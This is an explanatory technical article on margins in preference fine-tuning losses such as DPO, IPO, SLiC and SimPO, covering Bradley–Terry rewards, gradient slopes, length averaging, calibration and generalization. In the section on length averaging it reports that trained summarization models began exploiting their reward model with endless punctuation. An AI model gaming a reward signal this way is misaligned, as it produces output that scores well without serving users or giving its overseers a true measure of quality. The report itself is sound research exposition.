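# Target margins and unbounded margins in preference fine-tuning, and how they affect generalization

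## What is being fitted when a model is tuned on preferences?

Preference fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to produce fluent text by training on a very large corpus and, usually, to follow instructions by training on worked examples. Neither earlier stage provides a direct signal about which of two passable answers people prefer. Preference fine-tuning provides that signal through comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a person, or a model standing in for a person, preferred. A prompt with its chosen and rejected responses is called a preference pair.

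Training on preference pairs makes the chosen response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model. The common methods differ in how wide they let this gap become. The loss in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known method, keeps falling as the gap grows. Other losses go flat at a threshold or reach their minimum at a fixed gap. Ranking the responses correctly requires some gap, but widening it also moves the model away from its starting point, and the model already had most of its abilities before this training.

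### From comparisons to rewards

The standard way to collect preference data, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), is to sample two responses to a prompt from the starting model and record which one labellers choose. (Many developers instead reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from other models.) People disagree, so each recorded choice has an underlying probability, which *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines as the share of people who would prefer one response to the other, given the prompt. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) observed that most datasets either had a single rater per pair or came with only the aggregated verdict, so a pair on which 95% of people agree can look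 exactly like one on which 55% agree.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these shares to scores. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a single number for its quality, and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% probability, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Unanimous preference, a probability of 100%, would require an infinite difference. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point of the reward is arbitrary.

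This assumes something about people that may not be true. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), 60% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, so Bradley–Terry implies that about 78% prefer A to C. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two familiar ways in which raters violate the assumption: their preferences can run in a circle, and groups of raters can have different tastes.

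Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when Bradley–Terry holds and the model is flexible enough, minimizing the usual loss on unlimited data recovers the true preference probabilities for the pairs compared in the data. When Bradley–Terry fails, the fit is the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, with more weight on pairs that appear often. In both cases, the guarantee covers only the compared pairs.

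### From rewards to a margin

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, has two steps. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons. They then train the language model to maximize

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model. To compute the KL divergence, one samples responses from the trained model, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, and averages the results. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The KL penalty, whose strength is set by β, keeps the language model near responses on which the reward model is accurate, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

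This objective has an exact solution. Write π for the trained model and π_ref for the reference model. For one prompt, the objective is the average, over responses drawn from π, of r − β log(π/π_ref). Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into −β log(π / (π_ref · e^(r/β))). Up to a constant, its average is −β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

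where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π\* is the optimum.

As a recipe this is useless, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference in reward between the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l, and in the difference Z cancels:

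r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β · [log(π\*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π\*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))]

The square bracket is the margin, h, in the notation of Azar and colleagues. It is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. The scaled margin is z = βh. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of the recorded choice is σ(z). DPO replaces π\* with the model being trained and minimizes −log σ(z), averaged over the pairs. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. But β times the log-ratio of trained to reference probability still works as a score for any response, and Rafailov and colleagues call this score the implicit reward.

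In the derivation, the margin h equals the reward difference divided by β. A reward difference of 1 therefore corresponds to h = 10 when β is 0.1 and to h = 2 when β is 0.5. A larger β means a smaller change from the reference model.

Nothing here ties the method to the logistic loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat the task as binary classification, with z as the classifier's output. The quantity of interest is the number of wrongly ranked pairs. That count is awkward to minimize directly, so one minimizes a convex stand-in, a surrogate loss. Each choice of surrogate gives a training method, and its ideal solution is again the KL-regularized optimum, for whichever reward minimizes the same surrogate. Most of the methods in use belong to one of three families:

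- An unbounded loss, such as the logistic loss of DPO, falls for as long as the margin grows.
- A saturating loss, such as the hinge loss of SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration), is flat once the margin reaches a threshold.
- A regression loss, such as the squared loss of IPO (Identity Preference Optimization, the proposal of Azar and colleagues), is lowest at one finite margin and rises on both sides of it.

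### One pair in numbers

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so for a paragraph of text it is a large negative number. Here are four invented ones, in nats:

| Response | Reference model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −70 | −72 | −2 |
| Rejected | −55 | −67 | −12 |

The margin is h = −2 − (−12) = 10. With β = 0.1, the scaled margin is z = 1, so the probability of the recorded choice is σ(1) = 0.73. The DPO loss on this pair has dropped from 0.69, its value at h = 0, to 0.31.

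This lowers the loss, even though the chosen response is now about seven times less likely than before. The margin is positive only because the rejected response's probability fell further. The trained model still gives the rejected response about 150 times the probability of the chosen one (e⁵, from the gap between −67 and −72). The implicit reward therefore ranks this pair correctly, but the raw log-probability ranks it wrongly. Chen and colleagues stress the distinction between these rankings and consider the raw one more practical, since people sample from the model itself, not from its ratio to the reference.

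More training does not necessarily correct the raw ranking. If 73% of people prefer the chosen response, the true reward difference is 1, and h = 10 is the optimum. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) centres its critique on the fact that when the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, the ideal solution favours it too. The paper concludes that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the reference model is not so skewed. That seems too strong, because Z cancels regardless of how the reference model ranks the responses, and by the paper's own formula the RLHF optimum also favours the rejected response. The argument does show that a positive margin measures a change from the reference model, and that the ranking can still be wrong after the correct change.

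Such pairs are common, at least in small models. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly by raw log-probability.

### Three meanings of generalization

People who compare these losses often say that one of them generalizes better, and they can mean quite different things by it.

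The meaning of generalization closest to the loss is ranking new pairs correctly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures this as the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The score can be either the implicit reward or the raw log-probability, and the choice can change the result, as the example shows. The test takes little compute because it doesn't require generating any text.

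Users care more about the quality of the model's new responses. The usual measure is the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a response sampled from the model to one from a baseline. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities, win rate is the only measure that respects both what people prefer and how often the model produces each response. Ranking accuracy doesn't respect how often the model produces each response, because it can give full weight to a pair that the model would almost never write.

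Generalization also includes behaviour on prompts or responses unlike the data, such as prompts from another domain, familiar answers in unfamiliar words, or kinds of response that no pair contained. How much this matters depends on coverage, which is how well the responses in the data represent those that a good model or a trained model would produce.

A model that ranks answers correctly may still rarely generate a correct one, partly because the implicit reward is relative to the reference model. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one, by an implicit-reward gap of δ, while the total probability of correct answers rises by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion samples, the trained model may still need about 45 million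 samples to produce one.

They also built a task of this kind, using the fact that finding a Hamiltonian cycle (a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to the start) is believed to be much harder than checking one. Each prompt described a graph, the chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response was an ordering of the vertices that did not form one. After training, the implicit reward of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. When asked to produce cycles, the same model got none right, even for graphs in its training set.

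Both responses in the worked example lost probability, so other responses must have gained it, but the DPO loss doesn't depend on which ones. Zhang and Ranganath point out that an update can improve the ranking of two responses in the data while moving more probability onto bad responses outside it, so that the loss and the win rate both fall. They extend this point to IPO and other methods that train directly on fixed pairs. The KL penalty in the original objective would reflect such a shift, because it is an average over the trained model's own samples, whereas DPO computes its margins only on responses in the dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, identify this difference as the root of the gap between DPO and RLHF.

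Ranking accuracy and win rate can move in opposite directions during training. Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia 2.8B through one epoch of DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. Ranking accuracy by raw log-probability and win rate rose together while the weights were still near those of the reference model. As the weights moved further away, win rate declined, although ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test pairs kept falling. The turning point may not be typical, because this was one small model judged on 500 responses to training prompts. A widely used assistant can also have low ranking accuracy. Llama 2 7B Chat, which was popular in its day, ranked only 40% of the pairs in one validation set correctly by raw log-probability. Length explains some of that, because longer responses have lower log-probabilities and chosen responses tend to be longer, but correcting for length raised the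 figure only to 53%.

RLHF with a separate reward model has a similar problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which a more accurate reward model did not lead to a stronger language model.

Accuracy at ranking new pairs is also a poor guide to behaviour away from the data, where performance depends heavily on whether the wording or the subject is new. Razin and colleagues trained four small models on prompts that asked for agreement or disagreement with a statement, using a handful of fixed replies. The implicit reward ranked every pair correctly on new prompts with the same replies. When they paraphrased the replies, its accuracy fell to about 2%, far below chance, while separate reward models trained on the same pairs stayed at 100%. The implicit reward depends on the particular tokens in a reply, and raising the probability of one wording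 can lower that of another with the same meaning. A change of subject did no comparable damage. After training on general chat data, implicit rewards ranked mathematics and code responses about as well as separate reward models did, or better.

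## How do the losses differ in the margin they ask for?

Tang and colleagues write all these losses in one form. The loss on a preference pair is f(z), where z is the scaled margin and f is a curve that slopes downward at z = 0, so that training begins by raising the chosen response relative to the rejected one. What happens to the margin after that depends on the shape of the curve further out. Four shapes matter most:

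| Loss | f(z) | Method | Where it is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | DPO | at no finite z |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | z = 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC | every z from 1 upward |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | none when Tang and colleagues wrote | every z from 1 upward |

The logistic curve is the DPO loss, −log σ(z), in another notation. The truncated quadratic is a hinge loss with a smoothed corner.

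The hinge in the table is a modified version of SLiC. Zhao and colleagues, who applied SLiC to human feedback in 2023, compared the raw log-probabilities of the two responses, without a reference model in the hinge. Their hinge loss stopped decreasing once the chosen response led by a constant δ. They also added a supervised term that trained the model to reproduce good responses, which helped keep it near its starting point. Tang and colleagues leave this term out. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* credits the hinge on log-ratios to the reference model to a later method, RSO. That page documents preference training in TRL, a widely used open-source library.

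### The push on one pair

One step of gradient descent on a single pair moves the model's weights in proportion to

−β f′(z) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

The bracket is the direction that raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, and it is the same for every loss in the table. The reference model's weights are frozen, so it doesn't appear in the bracket and affects only z. The losses therefore differ only in the slope f′(z), which determines how much each pair counts and in which direction. For DPO the slope is −σ(−z). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, gives the size of this slope as σ(implicit reward of the rejected response − implicit reward of the chosen one), which is largest for the pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly.

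The slopes at five values of z are as follows. Training widens the margin where the slope is negative and narrows it where the slope is positive.

| Loss | z = −3 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −0.95 | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.12 | −0.007 |
| Squared | −8 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Hinge | −1 | −1 | kink | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | −8 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every pair starts in the z = 0 column because the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model. At the first step, each of these losses therefore gives all pairs equal weight, and adjusting the learning rate can compensate for the difference between a slope of −0.5 and one of −2. The losses begin to behave differently only as the margins spread out. Tang and colleagues show that while the margins are small, the smooth losses all behave like IPO with a rescaled β.

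A pair can reach z = −3 if its label is wrong, or if training on other pairs drags it the wrong way. Compared with its value at the start, the slope on such a pair is four times as large under the squared loss, almost twice as large under the logistic loss and unchanged under the hinge. Tang and colleagues list two further curves that are more extreme. Under the exponential loss, e⁻ᶻ, the slope grows twentyfold between z = 0 and z = −3. Under the Savage loss, 1/(1 + eᶻ)², it shrinks to about a third, so that training half gives up on pairs it ranks badly wrong. That can be an advantage when some labels are mistaken, and Tang and colleagues note that the Savage loss has proved robust to outliers in ordinary classification. (They include it among the convex losses, but it levels off at 1 for very negative z, so it isn't convex.)

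### Past the target

The logistic loss has no target margin. Its slope shrinks roughly as e⁻ᶻ and never reaches zero, so the margin keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Suppose a pair is trained alone at a fixed learning rate, and its margin grows in proportion to the slope. If the margin reaches z = 1 in 100 steps, it reaches z = 5 in about 5,600 and z = 10 in about 810,000. In this idealized case, the length of the run limits the margin even though the loss does not. Growth slows less in real training because the usual optimizer, Adam, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. When the slopes on all pairs shrink together, the steps therefore shrink much less.

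Unlimited growth in the margin also requires labels that never conflict. If the data contained the same pair many times with some of the labels reversed, the opposing gradients would balance at a finite margin. Most datasets have one label per pair, and a large model can fit nearly all of those labels. Tang and colleagues observe that when a model can rank the data perfectly, the logistic loss finds much the same boundary between right and wrong as the hinge loss but keeps increasing the size of the predictions toward infinity.

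Under the hinge loss, a pair stops contributing to the gradient once its margin z reaches 1. Its margin can still change because all pairs share the same weights, so updates from other pairs can raise it to 3 or lower it back to 0.8. The pair's own loss does not counteract a rise above 1. If the margin falls to 0.8, the pair's gradient returns at full strength under the hinge and at a fifth of its initial strength under the truncated quadratic.

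The squared loss opposes the upward drift. Above z = 1, training lowers the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, even though the model already ranks them correctly. It narrows the margin at z = 5 as strongly as it widens it at z = −3. This makes little sense for a classifier, because it penalizes a confident right answer as much as a bad mistake. It makes more sense as a limit on how far the model may move. The loss expands to 1 − 2z + z², where the −2z term rewards separation at a constant rate and the z² term penalizes any departure from the reference model's log-ratio, in either direction. Azar and colleagues present this as the advantage of IPO, which always regularizes its solution toward the reference model by controlling the gap.

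### A target and a shift

The phrase "target margin" has a second use, and it has caused a good deal of confusion. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) subtracts a constant γ inside a logistic loss:

−log σ(u − γ)

Here u is β times the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, with no reference model. The usual name for γ is the target reward margin. *TPO Trainer*, the documentation for a related method, uses the same term for a constant added to a Bradley–Terry objective.

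Subtracting γ shifts the logistic loss curve to the right without changing its shape. When u reaches γ, the supposed target, the slope is −0.5, the same as DPO's at the first training step. The slope shrinks to −0.007 at u = γ + 5 but never reaches zero. "Margin shift" is a better name for such a constant, because subtracting it encourages more separation without setting a limit.

The shift matters most for pairs in the middle of the range. With γ = 1, the slope at u = 1 is −0.50 instead of −0.27, and at u = 2 it is −0.27 instead of −0.12. Both slopes are close to −1 for pairs that the model ranks wrong by a large margin. For pairs it ranks correctly by a large margin, the shift multiplies every slope by nearly e^γ, about 2.7, so their relative weights hardly change.

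In a hinge or squared loss, by contrast, γ would be redundant with β. The hinge max(0, γ − βh) equals γ · max(0, 1 − (β/γ)h), which is the ordinary hinge with β and the overall scale changed. Its finite target is h = γ/β. In the logistic loss, β and γ have separate effects, because β controls how quickly the gradient shrinks as the margin grows and γ controls where it starts to shrink. RePO, a later method, replaces SimPO's logistic loss with a hinge, so the gradient becomes zero once the margin reaches the target set by γ.

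### The shift already inside DPO

DPO has a shift of its own, which a rearrangement of the formula brings out. Let g be the raw gap, log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), and let g_ref be the same gap under the reference model. The margin is then h = g − g_ref, and Azar and colleagues write the DPO loss in the equivalent form

−log σ(βg − βg_ref)

Read this way, DPO is a logistic loss on the raw gap with a shift of βg_ref, which differs from pair to pair.

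In the invented example from the previous section, g_ref was −70 − (−55) = −15. With β = 0.1, the shift is therefore −1.5, and the loss falls to 0.31 at a raw gap of −5. If the reference model had instead favoured the chosen response by 15 nats, the shift would be +1.5, and the loss would fall to 0.31 only at a raw gap of 25.

DPO requires the most raw separation on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly, and the least on pairs that it ranks wrongly. A loss designed to repair the raw ranking would do the opposite. DPO was instead derived so that the same strength of preference produces the same change from the reference model, wherever that model started. Some later methods deliberately shift the margin for each pair according to how much better the chosen response is.

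Chen and colleagues analyse the IPO loss in the same way. At zero loss, the raw gap equals g_ref plus the target. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than the target, a model that fits the pair perfectly must still rank it wrongly by raw log-probability. With a target of 5 nats, the example pair ends at a raw gap of −10, and only a target above 15 would correct it. DPO has no finite target. At β = 0.1, the raw ranking of this pair flips once z passes 1.5, where the slope has shrunk in size to −0.18 but training still widens the gap.

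SimPO and the original SLiC set the same target for the raw gap of every pair, but the pairs don't all start at the same point on the loss curve. A pair with a raw gap of −15 and a pair with a raw gap of +15 have different weights from the first step of training.

### Converting β and τ into nats

In IPO, a setting of 0.1 can mean a target margin of 5 nats or 10, depending on how the loss is written. The original paper calls the setting τ, and the target is h = 1/(2τ). In the form (z − 1)², with z = βh, the target is h = 1/β. The two targets are equal when β = 2τ.

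The factor of two comes from the way Azar and colleagues count comparisons. They use each recorded comparison twice. With the chosen response first, the loss regresses h toward 1/τ, and with the order reversed, it regresses the margin toward 0. The average of the two squared errors is

½ [(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so the best margin lies halfway between the two values, at 1/(2τ).

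Later papers have kept the formula, but some use different letters. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) retains τ. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) has a target of 1/(2β), so its β is the original τ. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) also use β for the original τ in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, where they write the loss as (½ − z)².

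| Source | Loss | Target for h | Target at a setting of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, IPO | (h − 1/(2τ))² | 1/(2τ) | 5 nats |
| Grinsztajn and colleagues, IPO | (½ − βh)² | 1/(2β) | 5 nats |
| Tang and colleagues, IPO | (βh − 1)² | 1/β | 10 nats |
| Tang and colleagues, SLiC | max(0, 1 − βh) | 1/β | 10 nats |

Hugging Face's current TRL documentation defines `beta` as the τ of the original paper for the IPO loss, and as the reciprocal of the margin for the hinge loss. At the default `beta` of 0.1, the IPO target is 1/(2β) = 5 and the hinge target is 1/β = 10. Experiments that run both losses at equal `beta` therefore compare different targets as well as different loss shapes. Older *TRL documentation* describes `beta` as the reciprocal of the gap for IPO too, which omits the factor of two.

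The versions of the squared loss also differ by a constant multiplier. With τ = 0.01, all three have their minimum at 50 nats, but their slopes with respect to h differ at the start of training. The slope is −100 for (h − 1/(2τ))², −1 for the original paper's version, which multiplies that square by τ, and −0.04 for (z − 1)². Adam cancels most of a constant multiplier, so this often makes little difference. It can matter when trainers cap the size of the gradient, which TRL does by default, or add a second loss whose weight they tuned for a different version.

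### What 5 nats means per token

A margin of 5 nats multiplies the probability ratio between the two responses by about 148. That change is spread over all their tokens, so the change at each token depends on the length. Take a pair in which both responses have the same number of tokens:

| Tokens in each response | Change per token for a 5-nat margin | Change in the probability ratio per token |
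|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 nats | 28% |
| 500 | 0.01 nats | 1% |

On long responses, a modest shift in style can overshoot the target. If training raises the log-probability of each token in the chosen response by 0.02 nats relative to the rejected one, the 500-token pair has a margin of 10 nats, twice the target, and IPO reduces it. The same shift gives the 20-token pair, which can be in the same batch, a margin of 0.4 nats, and IPO is still increasing it at nearly full strength.

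A common remedy is to divide each log-probability by the response's length before taking the difference:

h_avg = (1/|y_w|) · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − (1/|y_l|) · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

where |y| is the number of tokens. The target is now in nats per token. An average of 5 nats per token amounts to 100 nats over 20 tokens and 2,500 over 500, with the probability ratio changing by a factor of 148 at every token. To restore a total of 5 nats, τ would have to rise from 0.1 to 2 for the short pair and to 50 for the long one.

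Averaging can change which response ranks higher when the two have different lengths. Suppose the chosen response has 500 tokens and has gained 5 nats, while the rejected one has 20 tokens and has gained 1. The summed margin is +4, but the averaged margin is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, so the same model now ranks the pair wrongly. Averaging also changes the gradient, because each token of the short response counts 25 times as much as a token of the long one.

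The averaged loss also has a different ideal solution. Grinsztajn and colleagues derive it by normalizing the reference model for length, applying the usual reward-tilted solution, and then undoing the normalization. The resulting log-ratio between the trained and reference models is proportional to the response's length, so for the same rewards, it may be 25 times as large for a 500-token response as for a 20-token one. This objective is coherent, but it differs from the KL-regularized one that DPO started from.

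The test of averaging used a summarization task, with Llama 2 7B as the model and a separate reward model as the judge. For IPO, the best β was 0.01 with summed log-probabilities and 0.3 with averaged ones. For DPO, the best values were 0.1 and 3. The paper's main text gives the difference as tenfold, but the values in the appendix differ by a factor of 30. The IPO settings look much closer when converted into margins. The summed version had a target of 50 nats, and the averaged version had a target of about 1.7 nats per token, or 67 to 100 nats for a summary of 40 to 60 tokens. Since the sweep tried values of β roughly a factor of three apart, the two settings may well describe the same preferred margin.

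Averaging had mixed effects on the summaries. During the first one and a half epochs, the averaged versions of both losses earned higher rewards at a given length. Later, their summaries grew longer than those of the summed versions, and all four methods began to exploit the reward model with endless punctuation, the averaged ones more so. By contrast, *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* found that length-normalized DPO was more stable across settings than ordinary DPO and produced shorter responses on average. Both results reflect averaging rather than the shape of the loss, so comparing summed DPO with averaged IPO cannot isolate the effect of a finite target.

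Software makes it easy to run such comparisons by accident. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.dpo* includes a switch for averaging. In TRL, averaged DPO is a separate loss type. *Add length-normalized sigmoid loss type to DPO trainer* (BrownianNotion, 2026) proposed the code for it, citing the recipe of the open models Tülu 3 and OLMo. Hugging Face's documentation now credits this loss to SimPO, but the proposed code has SimPO's averaging without its shift.

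TRL has averaged log-probabilities over tokens by default for IPO. Its older documentation says this follows the IPO paper, but Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that the paper didn't discuss averaging and tested IPO only on toy problems with a handful of possible actions, where the issue of tokens never arose. Hugging Face's current documentation for the DPO trainer doesn't say whether IPO averages. *TPO Trainer* lists an IPO option computed on "length-normalized log-probabilities", so the DPO trainer probably still averages too.

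If the IPO loss is averaged over tokens, the default `beta` of 0.1 sets a target margin of 5 nats per token, and few runs will come near it. A chosen response that starts at −1 nat per token can gain at most 1 nat per token, at which point every token has probability 1, so the rejected response would have to lose at least 4 nats per token. At an averaged margin of 0.5, which is already a large change, the slope of the loss is still 90% of its starting value. In that range the squared loss is almost linear, and the margin never reaches the target, beyond which IPO, unlike DPO, would pull it back.

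## What margin does each loss settle on, given how far people agree?

The targets in the previous section apply when every label for a pair favors the same response. When people disagree, some labels raise the margin and others lower it, and the best margin is where these effects cancel.

Take two responses to one prompt. Let η be the share of people who prefer the first, and let z be the scaled margin of the first over the second. A label for the first response contributes f(z) to the loss and a label for the second contributes f(−z), so over many labels the average loss is

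η f(z) + (1 − η) f(−z)

The z that minimizes this average is the population minimizer, the margin a loss would settle on if everyone had voted.

For the logistic loss, the derivative of the average is σ(z) − η. It is zero when the predicted probability σ(z) equals η, the true share of people who prefer the first response, so the best margin z is log(η / (1 − η)), the log-odds of the preference. The squared loss averages to z² − 2(2η − 1)z + 1, which is lowest at z = 2η − 1, the share who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second. For the hinge loss, the average between z = −1 and z = 1 is a straight line, 1 − (2η − 1)z, which slopes down toward the majority's side. If the majority prefers the first response, the minority's labels make the average rise past z = 1, so the best z is 1 however small the majority is. By the same reasoning, the best z is −1 if the majority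 prefers the second response.

Dividing by β gives the margin h in nats. With β = 0.1 (for IPO, τ = 0.05 in the notation of Azar and colleagues), the best margins are:

| Share who prefer the first response | Logistic (DPO) | Squared (IPO) | Hinge (SLiC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 29.4 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 9.8 | 10 |
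| 1.0 | infinite | 10 | anything from 10 up |

Near an even split, DPO's best margin is about twice IPO's at the same β. The gap widens as agreement rises. An increase in agreement from 95% to 99% adds 16.5 nats to the margin under DPO and 0.8 under IPO.

The truncated quadratic, a hinge with a smoothed corner, has the same best margin as the squared loss on every contested pair. On a unanimous pair, it is flat at margins of 10 nats or more. A loss can therefore set larger margins for stronger preferences without penalizing margins above the target, because the minority's labels limit the margin on contested pairs.

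### Direction and strength

A loss is calibrated if minimizing it always ranks the majority's choice higher, and all of these losses are calibrated. The slope of the average loss at z = 0 is (2η − 1) f′(0), and f′(0) is negative, so when a majority prefers the first response, the average loss falls as z rises from zero. If the loss is convex, the minimum of the average must therefore be at a positive z, whether or not the loss has a target margin.

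A proper loss also recovers η itself. Strictly, "proper" describes losses on predicted probabilities, so a fixed formula must first convert z into a probability. The formula is σ(z) for the logistic loss and (1 + z)/2 for the squared loss. No formula works for the hinge loss, because its best margin is the same at 51% agreement as at 95%. That margin reflects which response most people prefer but not how many prefer it, so the hinge loss moves the model as far for a near-tie as for a near-consensus.

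*DPO Unchained* (2025) traces DPO's loss to Leonard Savage's theory of proper losses and argues that a method of this kind needs neither the Bradley–Terry model nor a convex loss. The Savage loss from the previous section is a non-convex example. It equals (1 − p)², with p = σ(z), while the IPO loss equals 4(1 − p)², with p = (1 + z)/2. Both score a predicted probability by its squared error, but on a unanimous pair only IPO has a finite optimum. The difference comes entirely from the formula that turns a margin into a probability. Under IPO's formula, p reaches 1 at z = 1, and a margin of z = 2 would correspond to a probability of 150%, which the loss penalizes.

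Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, put a number on how calibration works for DPO. Their measure of success, contextual preference accuracy, is ranking accuracy by implicit reward, judged against the verdict of a random rater. If 80% of people agree on every pair, no model can score above 80%. They prove that

best possible accuracy − actual accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

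where the excess loss is the gap between the model's average logistic loss and the lowest that any predictor could reach.

The proof starts with a single pair, where the excess loss is the KL divergence between the true probability η and the predicted one. Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between these probabilities by the square root of half that divergence. Ranking the pair wrongly lowers expected accuracy by |2η − 1|, which is at most twice the difference, because the predicted probability is then on the wrong side of one half. Combining the two bounds gives the result for one pair, and Jensen's inequality extends it to the average.

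This guarantee is weak in practice. An excess loss of 0.02 nats is small compared with the 0.69 nats at which training starts, but it still allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points. Guaranteeing a shortfall of no more than one point would require an excess loss of 0.00005 nats. Wills and colleagues present the inequality as a standard consequence of older theory and describe their main contribution as showing what happens when no set of scores fits the preferences.

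### What a score per response cannot express

The table treats each pair separately. DPO can't fully do that when a prompt has three or more responses, because it gives each response one score and predicts every preference from the difference between two scores. For any three responses A, B and C, the differences A minus B, B minus C, and C minus A must sum to zero.

The log-odds of real preferences need not sum to zero around a triangle. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. The majority's order is A, B, C, with no cycle, but the log-odds around the triangle sum to 0.41 + 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.85. The closest scores, by least squares on the log-odds, predict 53%, 64% and 67%, and a larger network would do no better if it still gave each response a single score.

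Wills and colleagues call the average squared value of this sum, over random triples of responses, the triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. They show that even with unlimited capacity, a score-based model's excess loss can be as large as 1/24 of the triangle-curl, and that this loss stays above a fixed fraction of the triangle-curl if all true and predicted probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1. For a finite dataset, their bound adds one term for limited network size and another for estimation error. The estimation term grows with the model's ability to fit random labels.

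The theory of target margins assumes finite log-odds, so it excludes truly unanimous preferences, which the paper leaves to future work. Its finite-sample guarantee also covers only models whose scores are clipped to a range from −B to B, which limits the scaled margin to 2B. The theorem for DPO relies on this limit, although ordinary DPO does not clip scores.

### Why one label looks like a consensus

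The bottom row of the table might look like a corner case, since few questions get a unanimous answer. Azar and colleagues argue that it is closer to the normal one. Their argument starts from a general objective, ΨPO:

maximize the average of Ψ(p(y preferred to y′)) − τ × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

Here y is a response from the trained model, y′ comes from μ, the distribution that supplied the responses for comparison, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. By the same steps as in the RLHF derivation, the optimum is

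π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(average of Ψ(p(y preferred to y′)) over y′, divided by τ)

DPO and RLHF correspond to choosing the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). If Bradley–Terry holds, Ψ of the probability that y is preferred to y′ equals r(y) − r(y′). Averaging this over y′ gives the reward of y minus a constant, so the objective becomes the one from RLHF.

Log-odds rise more steeply as the preference rate approaches 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% increases the log-odds as much as going from 50% to 91%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, and dividing them by a larger τ leaves them infinite, so the optimum gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of τ. The KL penalty is still in the objective but no longer affects the optimum.

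With finite data, a preference can look unanimous when it isn't. Azar and colleagues take a pair on which 80% of people agree. Three labels for that pair will all match 52% of the time. Most pairs have only one label, so their preferences always look unanimous. At β = 0.1, the best DPO margin for the 80% pair is 13.9 nats, but when DPO is fitted to a single label, the best margin is infinite, and one time in five it is in the wrong direction.

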